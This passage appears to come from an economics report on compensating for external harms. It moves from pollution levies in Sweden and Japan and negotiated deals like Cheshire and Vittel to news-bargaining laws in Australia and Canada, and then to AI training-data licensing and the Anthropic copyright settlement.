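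Naturvårdsverket estimates that air pollution causes 6,700 early deaths a year in Sweden and costs the country 168 billion kronor. The plants that pay the charge cause only a small part of this harm, since traffic is the largest source of nitrogen oxides. None of the 573 million kronor they pay goes to people with damaged lungs, who benefit only through cleaner air. Baumol and Oates thought that was all they should get. The size of that benefit is uncertain. Cuevas, Nachtigall and colleagues (2024) reviewed 58 studies of how carbon pricing affects health in *Health co-benefits and trade-offs of carbon pricing*, and all of them were modelling exercises.

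After courts held several companies liable for making their neighbours ill, Japan passed a law in 1973 that charged factories for their sulphur emissions and used most of the money for medical bills and pensions. People with asthma or bronchitis qualified if they had lived or worked long enough in one of 41 designated areas, and they did not have to prove whose smoke had made them ill. At its peak the scheme supported around 100,000 people.

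The scheme's success in reducing pollution caused a financial problem. Emissions fell while the number of patients kept rising, so the government had to keep raising the charge on each unit of sulphur, and factories were paying for illnesses caused by earlier emissions. The rate was now set to cover the cost of compensation and no longer reflected the harm done by an extra tonne. Industry campaigned against the scheme, and in 1988 the government stopped accepting new patients. A levy that funds compensation tends to develop this problem whenever the harm outlasts the activity that caused it.

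### Two negotiated deals

Private bargains over pollution are rare enough that a few have become famous. American Electric Power owned a coal-fired power station beside the village of Cheshire, Ohio. In 2001 the company installed equipment to reduce nitrogen oxides, but the equipment increased the sulphuric acid in the exhaust, which drifted over the village in blue clouds. In 2002 the company agreed to buy most of the village, which had 221 residents, for $20 million. Homeowners received roughly three times what their houses were worth, and in return gave up the right to sue over their health or property.

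Gideon Parchomovsky and Peter Siegelman studied the sale in *Selling Mayberry* (2004) and found little of the holding out that bargaining theory predicts. A house in an emptying village loses much of its value, so nobody wanted to be the last to sell. This pressure helped the company complete the deal, but some residents may have sold because their neighbours were leaving rather than because they were satisfied with the price.

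The company paid the people most affected, which most pollution charges do not do. But it bought the neighbours out without having to stop the pollution, and the deal left out people further downwind. The two sides could bargain only because the victims lived in one place and knew who was responsible.

The Vittel mineral water company in north-eastern France, which later became part of Nestlé, paid nearby dairy farmers to change their methods because nitrates from their farms were seeping towards its springs. The farmers were breaking no rule, but French law forbids bottlers to treat natural mineral water for nitrates, so the company could have lost its main product. Danièle Perrot-Maître's *The Vittel payments for ecosystem services* (2006) describes how the company persuaded the farmers to give up maize and chemical fertiliser. The company paid each farm about €200 a hectare a year for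 five years, provided new equipment and let farmers use land it had bought. All 26 farms in the area eventually joined. The programme cost about €24 million in its first seven years, or over €900,000 a farm.

This is the kind of bargain Coase described. It took about ten years of research and negotiation, even with only 26 sellers and one buyer that had a great deal to lose. A charge on fertiliser might have cost less to run, but it would have raised costs for farmers all over France to protect one set of springs.

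### Voluntary agreements

Governments also negotiate, usually by accepting a promise from an industry in place of a tax or a rule. In 1991 the EPA asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. They reached the second target a year early. However, their releases had already been falling, and Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna found in 2007 that the programme had not speeded up the decline. The law was also phasing out two of the chemicals anyway because they damaged the ozone layer. An OECD review in 2003 found that most voluntary schemes met their targets, but few improved on what would have happened without them.

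Britain allows a direct comparison between negotiated targets and a tax. In 2001 the government began taxing businesses' energy use, with an 80% discount for firms in certain industries that agreed to energy-saving targets. Ralf Martin, Laure de Preux and Ulrich Wagner compared plants that paid the full rate with plants that had the discount. Because firms chose whether to sign agreements, the researchers used the eligibility rules, which depended on earlier pollution law, to estimate the tax's effect. Paying the full tax reduced a plant's electricity use by about a fifth relative to plants with agreements, with no significant effect on jobs, revenue or closures. The negotiated targets evidently gave firms less reason to save electricity than the full tax did.

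A negotiated scheme can work better if firms have to pay into it. Norway's government taxes nitrogen oxides but exempts companies that contribute to an industry fund, which helps pay for their pollution controls. Firms that refuse to take part still owe the tax, so they have a reason to join. An industry's promise is worth much less when the government has no such alternative ready.

### From tonnes to books

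These methods apply directly to the gas turbines that power some data centres. A regulator can meter their nitrogen oxides as Sweden does, and charge for them without identifying the victims. A charge on training could also use something easy to count, such as the number of works copied. But each kilogram of nitrogen oxide adds to the damage whoever emits it, while copying a book may cost its author a great deal or nothing. The Amazon figures suggest that an author's losses depend on how many AI-written books appear in the same genre, which a count of copied works does not measure.

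The damage from sulphur was also hard to value, and the first estimates were badly wrong. Researchers could correct them because people in some towns had breathed much dirtier air than people in others for years. Few such comparisons exist for book authors, because chatbots became available to writers in every genre and almost every country within a few months. The stock-photo studies needed a platform or a group of photographers that the change had not affected. On Amazon, the closest thing to an unaffected group is fantasy and horror, where AI text arrived last, and that difference will disappear as AI text spreads.

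Japan paid everyone in a defined group without requiring proof of cause. That worked tolerably well because doctors could diagnose asthma and officials could check addresses. A fund for authors could check who had published a book before a certain date, but it would have no test for harm equivalent to a diagnosis. It would therefore pay a novelist whose sales had collapsed by the same rule as one whose sales had doubled.

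## Forced bargaining between platforms and news publishers

Governments have tried to get money from Google and Facebook for newspapers and broadcasters by telling the platforms to bargain and threatening to have arbitrators set the price if talks failed. This approach falls between a pollution charge, which polluters can't negotiate, and a voluntary deal like the power company's purchase of the village of Cheshire. Australia adopted it in 2021 and Canada in 2023, and the platforms reacted so differently that the two laws work as a natural experiment.

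Publishers complain that the platforms display their headlines and have taken the advertising that used to pay for reporters. Losing advertisers to a rival is a pecuniary harm, like a bakery losing customers to a competitor. A better argument for intervening is that journalism helps people who never pay for it. A reporter who exposes a corrupt council benefits every resident, including those who never read the story. That is a reason to fund journalism, but it does not show that search engines should fund it.

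### One offer from each side

Australia's News Media Bargaining Code took effect in March 2021. Platforms had to bargain under it only if a minister "designated" them, and the minister first had to consider whether a platform had already made enough deals with publishers. A designated platform would have to negotiate with any registered news business that asked. If talks and mediation failed, either side could go to a panel of arbitrators. Each side would propose a lump sum, and the panel would pick one. The panel could alter an offer only if it thought both would seriously harm news coverage or consumers.

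This method is called final-offer arbitration, and American baseball uses it for players' salaries. Ordinary arbitrators may split the difference, which gives both sides a reason to exaggerate. When the panel must choose one offer, an extreme offer will probably lose. Suppose the panel picks whichever offer is closer to the sum it considers fair, and both sides think that sum is equally likely to be anything from A$20 million to A$40 million. The publisher's best strategy is to ask for A$40 million, and the platform's is to offer A$20 million. Each wins half the time, so the average award is A$30 million. If the publisher asks for A$44 million instead, its chance of winning drops to 40% and its average award to A$29.6 million. Both sides can work this out beforehand, settle near A$30 million and save legal fees.

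But the offers converge only if the parties can predict the panel's decision. If the fair sum could be anything from zero to A$200 million, the best offers are zero and A$200 million. For news, the range is that wide. In 2023 Patrick Holder and colleagues estimated that Google and Meta, Facebook's parent company, owed American publishers about $12 billion to $14 billion a year, assuming the two sides should split their joint gains equally. In 2025 Google reported a test in which it hid European publishers' news from 1% of users in eight countries. Use of its services fell by 0.8%, and its advertising revenue did not measurably change. Google ran the test to support its bargaining position, and a short trial on a small share of users cannot show what would happen once everyone knew Google had no news.

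### Why nobody had to be designated

No arbitration panel ever met because no minister designated a platform. Google had threatened to withdraw its search engine from Australia, and Facebook blocked news there for about a week in February 2021. Facebook lifted the block after the government amended the bill to allow more time for private deals. The Market Online reported that Facebook signed letters of intent with three Australian publishers the day after Parliament passed the law.

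Before the bill, a platform that refused to pay lost nothing. Afterwards, refusing could lead to compulsory arbitration with every registered publisher and a ruling that other countries might copy. A platform could avoid both by voluntarily paying enough publishers. The code therefore worked by leaving platforms worse off if they made no deal, and part of the price they paid was for avoiding designation under the code. In Fortune (2021), the media scholar James Meese thought Google was paying more than market value for deals that excluded its search engine.

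The Australian Treasury (2022) reviewed the code's first year and counted over 30 agreements, which it considered "highly unlikely to have been made without the Code." That is probably right for most of them, though Google was already paying publishers in other countries through News Showcase, so some Australian publishers might have been paid anyway. The Treasury could not judge whether the terms were fair, because the contracts were confidential and the review team never received them. Crikey (2022) reported that this secrecy had hampered efforts to understand the code's full effect. The Treasury suggested that the government consider giving the competition regulator more power to demand information about the deals.

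Estimates of what the deals are worth therefore come from people with an interest in the code's reputation. An opposition senator whose party wrote the code put the deals at a reported A$250 million a year (Henderson 2026, *News Media Bargaining (Administration) Bill 2026, second reading debate*). Rod Sims, who designed the code as head of the competition regulator, wrote in The Guardian that publishers had received about A$1 billion in total. An anonymous source in Capital Brief put Meta's share at A$70 million a year. These figures are roughly consistent, since three years at A$250 million and two more without Meta's share come to about A$1.1 billion.

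Large companies did well. Google reportedly paid the broadcasters Seven and Nine more than A$30 million a year each. Sims says the platforms signed with "virtually all publishers," but Facebook turned down SBS, the public multilingual broadcaster, and The Conversation, which publishes articles by academics. An independent study, *Australia's News Media Bargaining Code*, concluded after a year that the code had partly corrected the imbalance between the platforms and major news media. Publishers did not have to spend the money on journalism. The ABC, Australia's national broadcaster, said it would use its share for regional reporting, but outsiders cannot trace how the other publishers spent theirs.

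### Meta stops paying

In March 2024 Meta announced that it would not renew its Australian deals. The contracts had run out, and Meta had no duty to bargain unless a minister designated it, though Henderson called the decision a breach of the law. The publishers had come to rely on the money. A few months later the media company Nine cut up to 200 jobs, blaming the loss of Meta's payments and weak advertising.

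The government could have designated Meta and forced it into arbitration. However, the code applied only to platforms that carried news, so Meta could avoid arbitration by removing news from Facebook and Instagram. Few people in Canberra would have doubted that Meta would do this, because it had already done so in Canada.

### Canada's two outcomes

Canada's Online News Act, passed in June 2023, also relied on compulsory bargaining and final-offer arbitration, but it applied directly to any platform that met its tests of size and market power, without designation. A platform could win an exemption if the broadcasting regulator found that its deals with publishers met a list of conditions. Both companies objected that they could not tell how much they would owe.

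Meta started blocking news for Canadian users in August 2023, before the duty to bargain took effect that December, so it did not have to bargain. The Daily Aus' *Tech giants face new News Bargaining Incentive levy* reported in 2026 that the block was still in place.

Google threatened to remove news as well, then negotiated with the government. In November 2023 it agreed to pay C$100 million a year, rising with inflation, in return for an exemption. This is close to a levy, except that Google helped set the amount. Draft regulations had implied about C$172 million from Google, and the parliamentary budget officer had forecast C$329 million a year from the Act as a whole. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, pointed out that the C$100 million would include Google's existing deals with Canadian publishers, so publishers would gain less than that amount.

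Regulations limit private broadcasters to 30% of the money and the public broadcaster, CBC/Radio-Canada, to 7%, which leaves at least 63% for newspapers and online outlets. These caps matter a lot, because the budget officer had expected broadcasters to receive about three quarters of the money. Within each group, the shares depend on how many hours journalists work. An official estimated that print and online outlets would get about C$17,000 per journalist. Google chose the Canadian Journalism Collective, founded by smaller independent outlets, to distribute the money, over a rival that the main newspaper and broadcasting associations supported.

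The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research group at McGill University and the University of Toronto, found that a year after Meta's ban began, Canadian outlets had lost 85% of their engagement (likes, comments and shares) on Facebook and Instagram. Other platforms did not make up for this, so their total engagement on social media fell by 43%. About 30% of local outlets had stopped posting on social media. Engagement does not measure readership, since people can still visit a newspaper's website, but local outlets depended on Facebook more than national ones did.

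Canadians' use of Facebook did not drop noticeably in the first weeks of the ban, according to data that Reuters obtained from two tracking firms. Only about one in five Canadians knew about the ban, and many still saw news on Facebook in screenshots that other users posted. Meta had given up very little, and the publishers, who were supposed to gain from the Act, lost Meta's payments and much of their audience.

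### Publishers who needed the traffic

European publishers had already learned how much they depended on the platforms. In 2013, Germany gave news publishers the right to charge platforms for showing excerpts from their articles. When Axel Springer, the country's largest newspaper publisher, stopped Google from showing excerpts from several of its sites, those sites' traffic from Google searches fell by about 40%. After two weeks, it let Google show the excerpts for free.

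Spain tried to prevent such concessions with a law that barred publishers from waiving payment. But Google could still leave, and it closed its Spanish news service in December 2014, before the law took effect. It did not reopen the service until 2022. The economists Joan Calzada and Ricard Gil found that daily visits to Spanish news sites fell by 8% to 14% after the closure.

Article 15 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive gave publishers a right over the online use of their articles for two years after publication. It does not cover links or "very short extracts." In France, Google responded by saying it would show excerpts only from publishers who licensed them for free, and most agreed. The French competition authority decided in 2020 that this was probably an abuse of Google's dominance. It ordered Google to negotiate payment and to leave its display of the articles unchanged in the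 meantime. In 2021 it fined Google €500 million for failing to negotiate in good faith. Google, now less able to withdraw the excerpts, signed deals with publishers.

Results in the EU have been patchy. The Council of the EU's *Policy questionnaire regarding lessons learned on Article 15 of the CDSM Directive* (2025) summarises answers from 19 governments. Eleven knew of licences under Article 15 and eight knew of none. Most of the licences are individual agreements, and their terms are often secret. One unnamed platform, almost certainly Google, has reached agreements covering more than 5,000 publications in 24 countries. One government reported that other platforms had not seriously engaged.

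Most governments have set up a process to help platforms and publishers agree, but the committees involved can typically only mediate, and often only after one party asks. Collective licensing has not solved the problem either. In one country, the culture ministry rejected a collecting society's proposed tariffs, several publishers withdrew, and the society gave up its authorisation. Two governments said that platforms were not interested in collective licences.

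Some of the governments were open to adding final-offer arbitration, while others worried that it would be slow or inflexible. One asked for penalties when a platform stops displaying articles during negotiations, as the French authority had in effect provided. Another suggested abandoning the right and supporting the press through tax-based subsidies.

### A charge that deals can offset

Australia responded to Meta by making payment independent of whether a platform carries news. The government announced the News Bargaining Incentive in December 2024, and Parliament passed it on 20 August 2026. According to the Australian Taxation Office, the law has been in force since 27 August and applies from the 2025–26 financial year.

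The charge is 2.75% of a platform's Australian digital advertising revenue. According to the law firm Johnson Winter Slattery (2026), it covers corporate groups with more than A$250 million in such revenue that run either a social network with over 5 million monthly Australian users or a search engine with over 10 million. The government expects it to apply to Google, Meta, TikTok and LinkedIn. A platform can reduce the charge by paying at least eight news groups. Each dollar paid cancels A$1.50 of the charge, or A$2 if the recipient is a small or medium-sized publisher. Payments to any one group can offset at most a quarter of the charge.

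The example is a platform with A$1 billion in advertising revenue. The last column assumes the platform pays 30% company tax and can deduct payments to publishers as a business expense. The charge is not deductible.

| What the platform does | What it pays | Cost after tax |
|---|---|---|
| Carries news, signs no deals | A$27.5 million | A$27.5 million |
| Removes all news, signs no deals | A$27.5 million | A$27.5 million |
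| Offsets the charge with large publishers | A$18.3 million | A$12.8 million |
| Offsets the charge with small publishers | A$13.8 million | A$9.6 million |

Under the old code, a platform that gained A$5 million a year from news and expected to pay A$20 million for it would be better off dropping news. Under the charge, dropping news saves nothing, and signing deals is by far the cheapest option. Payments that support news production also count toward reducing the charge, so a platform that bans news could presumably still lower its bill by signing deals.

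Henderson and Sims had favoured a different fix, treating a platform as carrying news whether or not it did. Arbitrators would then have had to price news that was not on the platform, and zero would have been a reasonable offer. A charge on advertising does not require valuing the news.

The American technology lobby attacks it for that reason. CCIA's *Australia's Final News Bargaining Tax Revisions Fail to Address Fundamental Concerns* (2026) objects that the charge applies even to a platform with no news, so it has no meaningful connection with what platforms gain from news. CCIA, whose members include Google and Meta, is right, but that connection let Meta escape the code. Without it, the charge does not price a benefit or an external cost. It works more like a tax on large advertising businesses that pays for journalism, and people should judge it as one.

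CCIA also argues that the charge breaches Australia's trade agreement with the United States because it makes tax relief depend on spending with local firms. The White House called an earlier draft "foreign extortion," according to AdNews' *News Bargaining Incentive passes parliament* (2026). Platforms can ask their own government to threaten tariffs even when they can no longer threaten to remove news.

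The law does not cover companies whose main product is a chatbot. Its definition of a search service excludes any service that relies solely or mainly on large language models, but includes search engines that use one to summarise their results. Google therefore owes the charge on the advertising around its AI summaries, while OpenAI owes nothing on ChatGPT. If people move from search engines to chatbots, the revenue that the charge depends on will shrink. The government is separately considering payment for AI training.

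### Who gains from the offset

The deals leave publishers as a group with less money than the charge would. ChannelNews reports government estimates that publishers would receive A$200 million to A$250 million a year if the platforms sign deals, and A$350 million to A$400 million if they pay the charge instead. Each dollar a platform spends on deals reduces its charge by at least A$1.50, which publishers would otherwise have shared.

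Even so, each publisher has a strong reason to sign. In the example, the largest useful deal with one big publisher is worth about A$4.6 million and cancels A$6.9 million of the charge. If the publisher refuses and nobody takes its place, the A$6.9 million goes into a public fund. The government sets aside 10% of the fund for the news agency AAP and grants to very small outlets, and divides the rest among publishers according to their number of editorial staff. A publisher with a tenth of eligible staff would get about A$600,000. It would also get a share of whatever the other platforms paid in, but it would get that even if it signed, because the law does not stop publishers with deals from claiming on the fund.

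Publishers therefore compete to be among those the platform chooses. A platform needs eight partners, but with a limit of 25% each, four large groups could account for the whole offset and the other four could receive token sums, unless the tax office treated those as avoidance. In August the government had briefly lowered the limit to 17%, which would have required at least six groups to share the offset. AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026) reported that Nine and News Corp objected and the government restored the 25% limit. The opposition also got the rate raised from 2.5% to 2.75%, because Henderson and others feared that publishers would receive less than under the 2021 deals. Because politicians depend on these companies for coverage, they may be more receptive to them than a royalty board would be.

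The incentive to sign deals came too late for the first year. Google and Meta use calendar-year accounts, so their first bills cover 2025, which ended before the law passed. The Australian Government counts only deals finalised before a platform's accounting period ends. UTS (2026), a commentary by media researchers at the University of Technology Sydney, therefore expects that the fund may start with a large sum. To claim from it, publishers must document their staff numbers and maintain them for a year, and they face fines if they fail to report.

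It is also unclear how much of the charge the platforms will bear themselves. After Britain and Austria taxed digital services in 2020, Google added surcharges to advertisers' bills at the same rates as the taxes, 2% in Britain and 5% in Austria. If Google does the same in Australia, its advertisers will be paying for newspapers.

The UTS researchers had argued for a plain tax, with the revenue shared out by a fair formula and no deals. They suspect that American trade objections influenced the government's decision to keep the link to bargaining, which lets the platforms choose which publishers they pay.

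## Contracts and settlements for AI training data

Companies whose main product is a chatbot owe nothing under Australia's new charge, but several pay publishers anyway. The Associated Press licensed part of its news archive to OpenAI in July 2023, and hundreds of deals have followed. AI developers sign these deals under threat of copyright lawsuits, whereas platforms signed under Australia's first code because of the threat of designation. The price of an AI license therefore depends on how each side expects a court to rule as well as on what the text is worth.

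### Who sells, who buys and at what price

*The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) lists 78 deals from 2020 to 2025, compiled from announcements, company filings and press reports. It describes the market as relatively concentrated. The sellers are mostly large media groups, platforms and image libraries, and OpenAI has been the most active buyer. Most contracts are private, so the list over-represents deals that one side wanted to publicise or had to disclose to investors. The table gives some of the terms.

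| Seller and buyer | What the buyer got | Reported price | Share for the people who made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp, OpenAI | News archive and current articles | Over $250 million for five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's services | None |
| Reddit, Google | Feed of users' posts | About $60 million a year | None |
| New York Times, Amazon | News, recipes and sport | $20–25 million a year | None |
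| Dotdash Meredith, OpenAI | Magazine articles | At least $16 million a year | None |
| Shutterstock; Meta, OpenAI, Google and Apple | Images and video | $25–30 million a deal | Some, through a fund |
| HarperCollins, Microsoft | Non-fiction books | $5,000 a title | Half |
| Freepik, unnamed AI firms | About 200 million images | About $6 million, or 2–4 cents an image | None |
| Independent music labels, European AI music firms | Recordings | €0.30–€2 a track | Some |
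| Video makers, OpenAI and Meta | Unpublished footage | $1–4 a minute | Paid directly |

News Corp's contract and Shutterstock's four deals are together worth more than $300 million, the minimum that Peukert gave for all deals by September 2025. These sums are still small compared with the sellers' other income. News Corp gets about $50 million a year from OpenAI, under 1% of its revenue.

Buyers pay a lump sum for large collections and a unit price for things they can count, such as books or minutes of video. They also pay people to produce new data. Mercor, a startup that hires doctors, lawyers and other experts to write training material, was taking in about $450 million a year by 2025. That is three times the yearly total of the four text deals at the top of the table, although part of it pays for Mercor's own services. The experts receive an hourly rate because nobody can copy their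 work before they have done it.

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report that only seven of 24 major deals paid the original creators, and that the other 17 rewarded only intermediaries. But their table has a plain "no" for only nine of those 17, though these include all the biggest text deals. The other eight are uncertain, partial or hardly licences at all, such as Salesforce's $8 billion purchase of a software company. At *Le Monde*, whose journalists have a strong union, staff receive 25% of the AI revenue.

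Small sellers also have a problem that would exist even if negotiating were free. Buyers want to inspect data before paying for it, but once they have inspected it, they can copy it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this the verification paradox. A well-known publisher can rely on its reputation, so the buyer needs to see less.

### Permission, access, answers and peace

A developer may be paying for permission to train, for access to articles behind a paywall or in a live feed, for the right to summarise them in a chatbot's answers, or for a promise not to sue. One contract often covers several of these, which makes its price hard to interpret.

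Reddit's $60 million deal with Google is the clearest case of paying for access. Sag points out that Reddit could not sue Google for infringement, because Reddit's users keep the copyright in their posts. The money mainly buys a reliable feed and removes any claim that Google broke the site's terms of use. Sag thinks OpenAI's contracts with News Corp and the German publisher Axel Springer are also mostly about access and summaries. A chatbot that searches the web can repeat an article almost word for word, so a developer has reason to license that use even if training turns out not to require a license.

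Matthew Stratton, a former lawyer for the Association of American Publishers, suggests in *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers' Works Is Feasible* (2025) that developers may call their contracts access agreements rather than licences as a legal tactic. American courts consider harm to the market for a work when deciding whether a use is fair, so a busy market in training licences would count against developers. Publishers have the opposite incentive, and might accept a low price to show that a market exists.

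Two cases come close to showing what permission alone is worth. A copy of a book costs perhaps $20, so nearly all of the $5,000 that Microsoft paid HarperCollins for each title must have been for permission or legal safety. In Britain, the Design and Artists Copyright Society (DACS) offered to license its members' copyright to almost every company that makes image generators. Many replied that they would wait to see what the government did about copyright law. DACS also offered a library of 200,000 images, some of which exist nowhere else, and nobody would pay for it. DACS's head of policy, Reema Selhi, told a House of Lords inquiry that companies probably thought they could get such images free (Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2025).

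Ed Newton-Rex, a former Stability AI executive who now campaigns for creators, gave evidence at the same hearing, in December 2025, on how fear of lawsuits affects licensing. He said he had seen the most demand for licences in music, where record labels are known for suing and often win. In the weeks before he spoke, two or three American media companies had settled with AI companies they were suing, in deals that included a licence. Warner's deals with the music startups Suno and Udio date from that time.

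### What the courts have done to the threat point

A developer that thinks there is a 20% chance a court will rule against it and award $3,000 a book should pay up to $600 a book to avoid the risk. If the chance falls to 2%, it should pay no more than $60. Three American cases have moved this maximum in different directions.

The legal startup Ross Intelligence asked Thomson Reuters for a licence to its legal database, Westlaw, and Thomson Reuters refused. Ross then paid a third party for training material derived from Westlaw. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide* explains that in February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled that this was not fair use, and counted harm to the potential market for licensing Westlaw as AI training data. On appeal, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, Thomson Reuters cited Ross's payment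 as proof that a licensing market existed, and Ross replied that it was the only company using Westlaw's legal summaries for AI. The appeals court upheld the decision in September 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls it the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

Two judges in California ruled the other way in June 2025. Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated ones was not. Two days later, Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey*. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) reports that he found Meta's use highly transformative, meaning it served a very different purpose from the books, so the authors needed decisive evidence of market harm. Both judges refused to count lost fees for training licences as harm. Counting them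 would let any owner defeat fair use by saying that it would have charged for a licence.

The dispute over what licences prove is now before Judge Stein in the OpenAI litigation. Sag (2026) argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* that contracts signed to gain access or avoid a lawsuit do not establish a broader market. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argues that "robust licensing markets for AI training exist." Developers and owners therefore sign contracts knowing that these are evidence in the cases that determine what later contracts will be worth.

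### The Anthropic settlement

The largest payment to authors so far came from a dispute over piracy. Anthropic had downloaded books from two pirate libraries, LibGen in 2021 and PiLiMi in 2022. Judge Alsup let the copyright owners of those books sue as a group over the downloads but not over the training, and set a trial for December 2025.

Under American law, a jury could have awarded between $750 and $150,000 for each registered book if it found that the copying was wilful. For 482,460 books, the total would have been between $362 million and $72 billion. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, about four times the minimum, and has to destroy the pirated files. At $20 each, it could have bought a copy of every book for less than $10 million, and by Judge Alsup's reasoning, training on those copies would have been legal. The settlement is therefore much better evidence of the price of piracy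 than of the price of training.

According to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, a book was eligible only if it had a standard identifying number and an American copyright registration made within five years of publication. To qualify for statutory damages, the book also had to be registered before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. Anthropic had downloaded about seven million works, including duplicates, and fewer than 500,000 qualified, according to Writer Beware's *The Anthropic Class Action Settlement*. Some authors lost their share because their publishers had failed to register the books. Macmillan has offered to compensate its own authors for the loss.

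Rightsholders claimed 91.3% of the eligible books in the Anthropic settlement, compared with around 10% in a typical class action. A payment of $3,000 is large enough to justify filing a claim, and the large publishers gave the administrator their authors' contact details. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reproduces the calculation.

| Where the $1.5 billion goes | Amount |
|---|---|
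| Lawyers' fees | $101.6 million |
| Lawyers' expenses | $2.6 million |
| Reserve for administration | $18.2 million |
| Awards to the three lead authors | $45,000 |
| Left for 440,490 books | $1,377.5 million, or $3,127 each |

The running costs come to 8.2%, excluding Anthropic's own legal costs, which is a little less than large European collecting societies spend. The lawyers had asked for $187.5 million, but the new judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, reduced the amount. Costs were also lower because the list of books was fixed and the official registry had already recorded who owned each one when its copyright was registered.

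By default, an author and a trade or university publisher each receive half of a book's payment. Authors who self-published or have recovered their rights receive all of it, and textbook payments follow the contract. An author with one eligible book and a publisher gets about $1,560. Bloomsbury, with 14,087 titles on the list, stands to receive roughly $21 million. Authors Alliance's *The Anthropic Settlement* (2025) expected the largest academic publishers to be among the main recipients. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Wizards of the Coast is giving up its share and passing about $1.2 million for some 400 *Dungeons & Dragons* books to the writers.

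The court gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. Three law firms filed two appeals over fees, and one rightsholder appealed over the exclusion of unregistered books and the size of the payments. The administrator scheduled a first instalment of $2,203.56 a book for the week of 23 November, for books whose claimants agreed on the split. Faisal reports that some authors have received it. The rest depends on Anthropic's last deposit, due around 19 December, 30 days after the company's shares began trading. A court-appointed special master will decide the splits that authors and publishers cannot agree on.

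The settlement has not ended the lawsuits. About 100 authors and publishers who opted out have sued Anthropic separately, presumably hoping for more than $3,000. In *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, Harfield (2026) counted eight new AI copyright cases that month.

### Can developers license enough text?

Sag thinks these contracts can never replace fair use for the most capable models. The few companies whose collections are worth negotiating for do not own enough text, and their text lacks the variety a general model needs. Nobody manages the rights to most of what people write online, so a rule requiring a licence for everything would make most of it unavailable for training.

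A book of 100,000 words is about 130,000 tokens, so HarperCollins's price of $5,000 a book comes to nearly four cents a token. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, which would cost about $580 billion at that rate. No developer would pay this much, and most web text is worth much less than a book. But even at a hundredth of that rate, the data would cost $5.8 billion, not counting the cost of finding the rights holders.

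Stratton addresses the narrower question of whether developers can license professional writing. The Association of American Publishers has about 110 members, and one large publisher can license more than 100,000 titles. Fifteen news groups account for 10% to 13.5% of the web addresses in three datasets of popular links that researchers have used to study training data. Dow Jones signed AI agreements with nearly 4,000 news publishers, though it already dealt with many of them through its news database, Factiva. In comments to the Copyright Office, developers gave mostly blog posts, forum comments and customer reviews as examples of text that nobody could license.

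Cost is not much of an obstacle for the largest companies. Paying $5,000 for each of the about 190,000 books in Books3, a pirated collection that several developers used, would cost $950 million. OpenAI was worth $157 billion in October 2024. According to a *New York Times* report that Stratton cites, Meta's managers discussed buying the publisher Simon & Schuster and worried that negotiating licences would take too long.

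Both arguments can be right. Those 190,000 books contain about 25 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of Llama 3's training text, so a developer could license every one of them and still need the rest of the web. Stratton's argument is hard to limit to professionals because copyright does not distinguish them from everyone else. A hotel review can have the same protection as a novel, so a court that required licences for novels would need a reason to excuse reviews. Stratton leaves amateur writing for separate analysis. Sag's argument is also limited, because being unable to license everything is a weak reason not to pay rightsholders who are easy to find. He accepts that it does not settle the legal question.

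Stratton also quotes Meta's statement that a model works equally well with or without any particular piece of content, so a publisher's refusal to license its work does a developer little harm, and most publishers cannot charge much.

### Collective licences on offer

Collecting societies have begun selling licences on behalf of copyright owners too small to negotiate. In July 2024 the Copyright Clearance Center (CCC), an American society for text, added AI rights to the annual licence it sells to businesses. An employee can put a licensed article into the company's internal AI system, but the licence does not cover training a chatbot for the public.

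Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency planned to go further in 2026, with a licence covering training, adapting existing models and use in answers. It covers text only, and owners must opt in. The agency's member societies represent more than 4,500 publishers and about 130,000 authors. DACS and another society for visual artists have not joined, because they cannot work out how to share the money without knowing whether a developer took a picture from a book, a magazine or a website.

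Evidence on price and take-up is thin, and most of it comes from the sellers. Serena Dederding, the agency's general counsel, told the Lords committee that its consultation had found support among owners and "real interest" from buyers. The buyers she described were businesses that want small models trained on reliable text and are anxious to comply with the law, not developers of the largest models. In *Collective Management*, which CCC published, Gervais and Finlay (2026) recommend direct contracts for valuable works with a limited use, and collective licences where each use is worth less than it would cost to negotiate. They concede that some desirable licences would still not happen. Sag doubts that CCC has obtained the necessary authority from the owners it claims to represent.

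An opt-in scheme may also miss many of the people it is meant to help. When Newton-Rex ran an opt-out scheme at an AI company, fewer than 10% of the people who could have withdrawn their work did so. He thinks many missed the email or did not understand it. For the same reasons, many people who would like the money would not sign up for an opt-in scheme.

### Contributor funds at image libraries

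Stock image companies already have a list of their contributors and a way to pay them, so they avoid most of the cost of finding owners. Shutterstock's contributor fund, set up in 2022, shares part of the money from each AI deal among contributors in proportion to how much of their material is in the dataset. Getty Images shares revenue from its own image generator with contributors, based partly on how many files each supplied and partly on what each earns from ordinary licences. Adobe has paid contributors a bonus based on how many images they had on its site and how often customers licensed those images.

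Suppose a $25 million deal covers 500 million files and contributors receive 20% of the money. They earn one cent a file, so a photographer with 2,000 pictures gets $20. These figures are illustrative, but Freepik's total price of 2–4 cents an image is close to the 5 cents a file they imply. A HarperCollins author who agreed to Microsoft's terms received $2,500 for one book.

None of these formulas measures what a picture added to the model, because nobody can trace that. Paying by the file rewards people who upload a lot, and paying by past sales rewards people who already sell well. The payments are also too small to affect photographers much. The studies of photo platforms found that contributors cut their uploads by about a fifth after AI arrived, and $20 would probably not persuade many of them to take more pictures.

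### Small owners and small developers

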